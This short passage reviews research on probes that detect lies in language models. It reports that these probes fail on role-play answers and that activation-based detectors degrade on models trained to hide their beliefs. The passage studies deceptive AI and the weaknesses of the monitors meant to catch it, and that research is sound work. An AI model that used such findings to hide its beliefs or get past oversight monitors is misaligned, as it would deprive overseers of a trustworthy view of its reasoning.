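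Probes still have trouble outside simple factual statements. Bürger and colleagues reported 94% accuracy on 104 clearly true or clearly false replies from role-play scenarios, but later tests were harder. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin, Bürger and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers that models gave while playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and many of the probes failed. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) found that lie detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but those based on internal activations did much worse on models trained to hide what they believed. A probe's "false" reading is therefore not yet reliable evidence that a model represents a statement as false.
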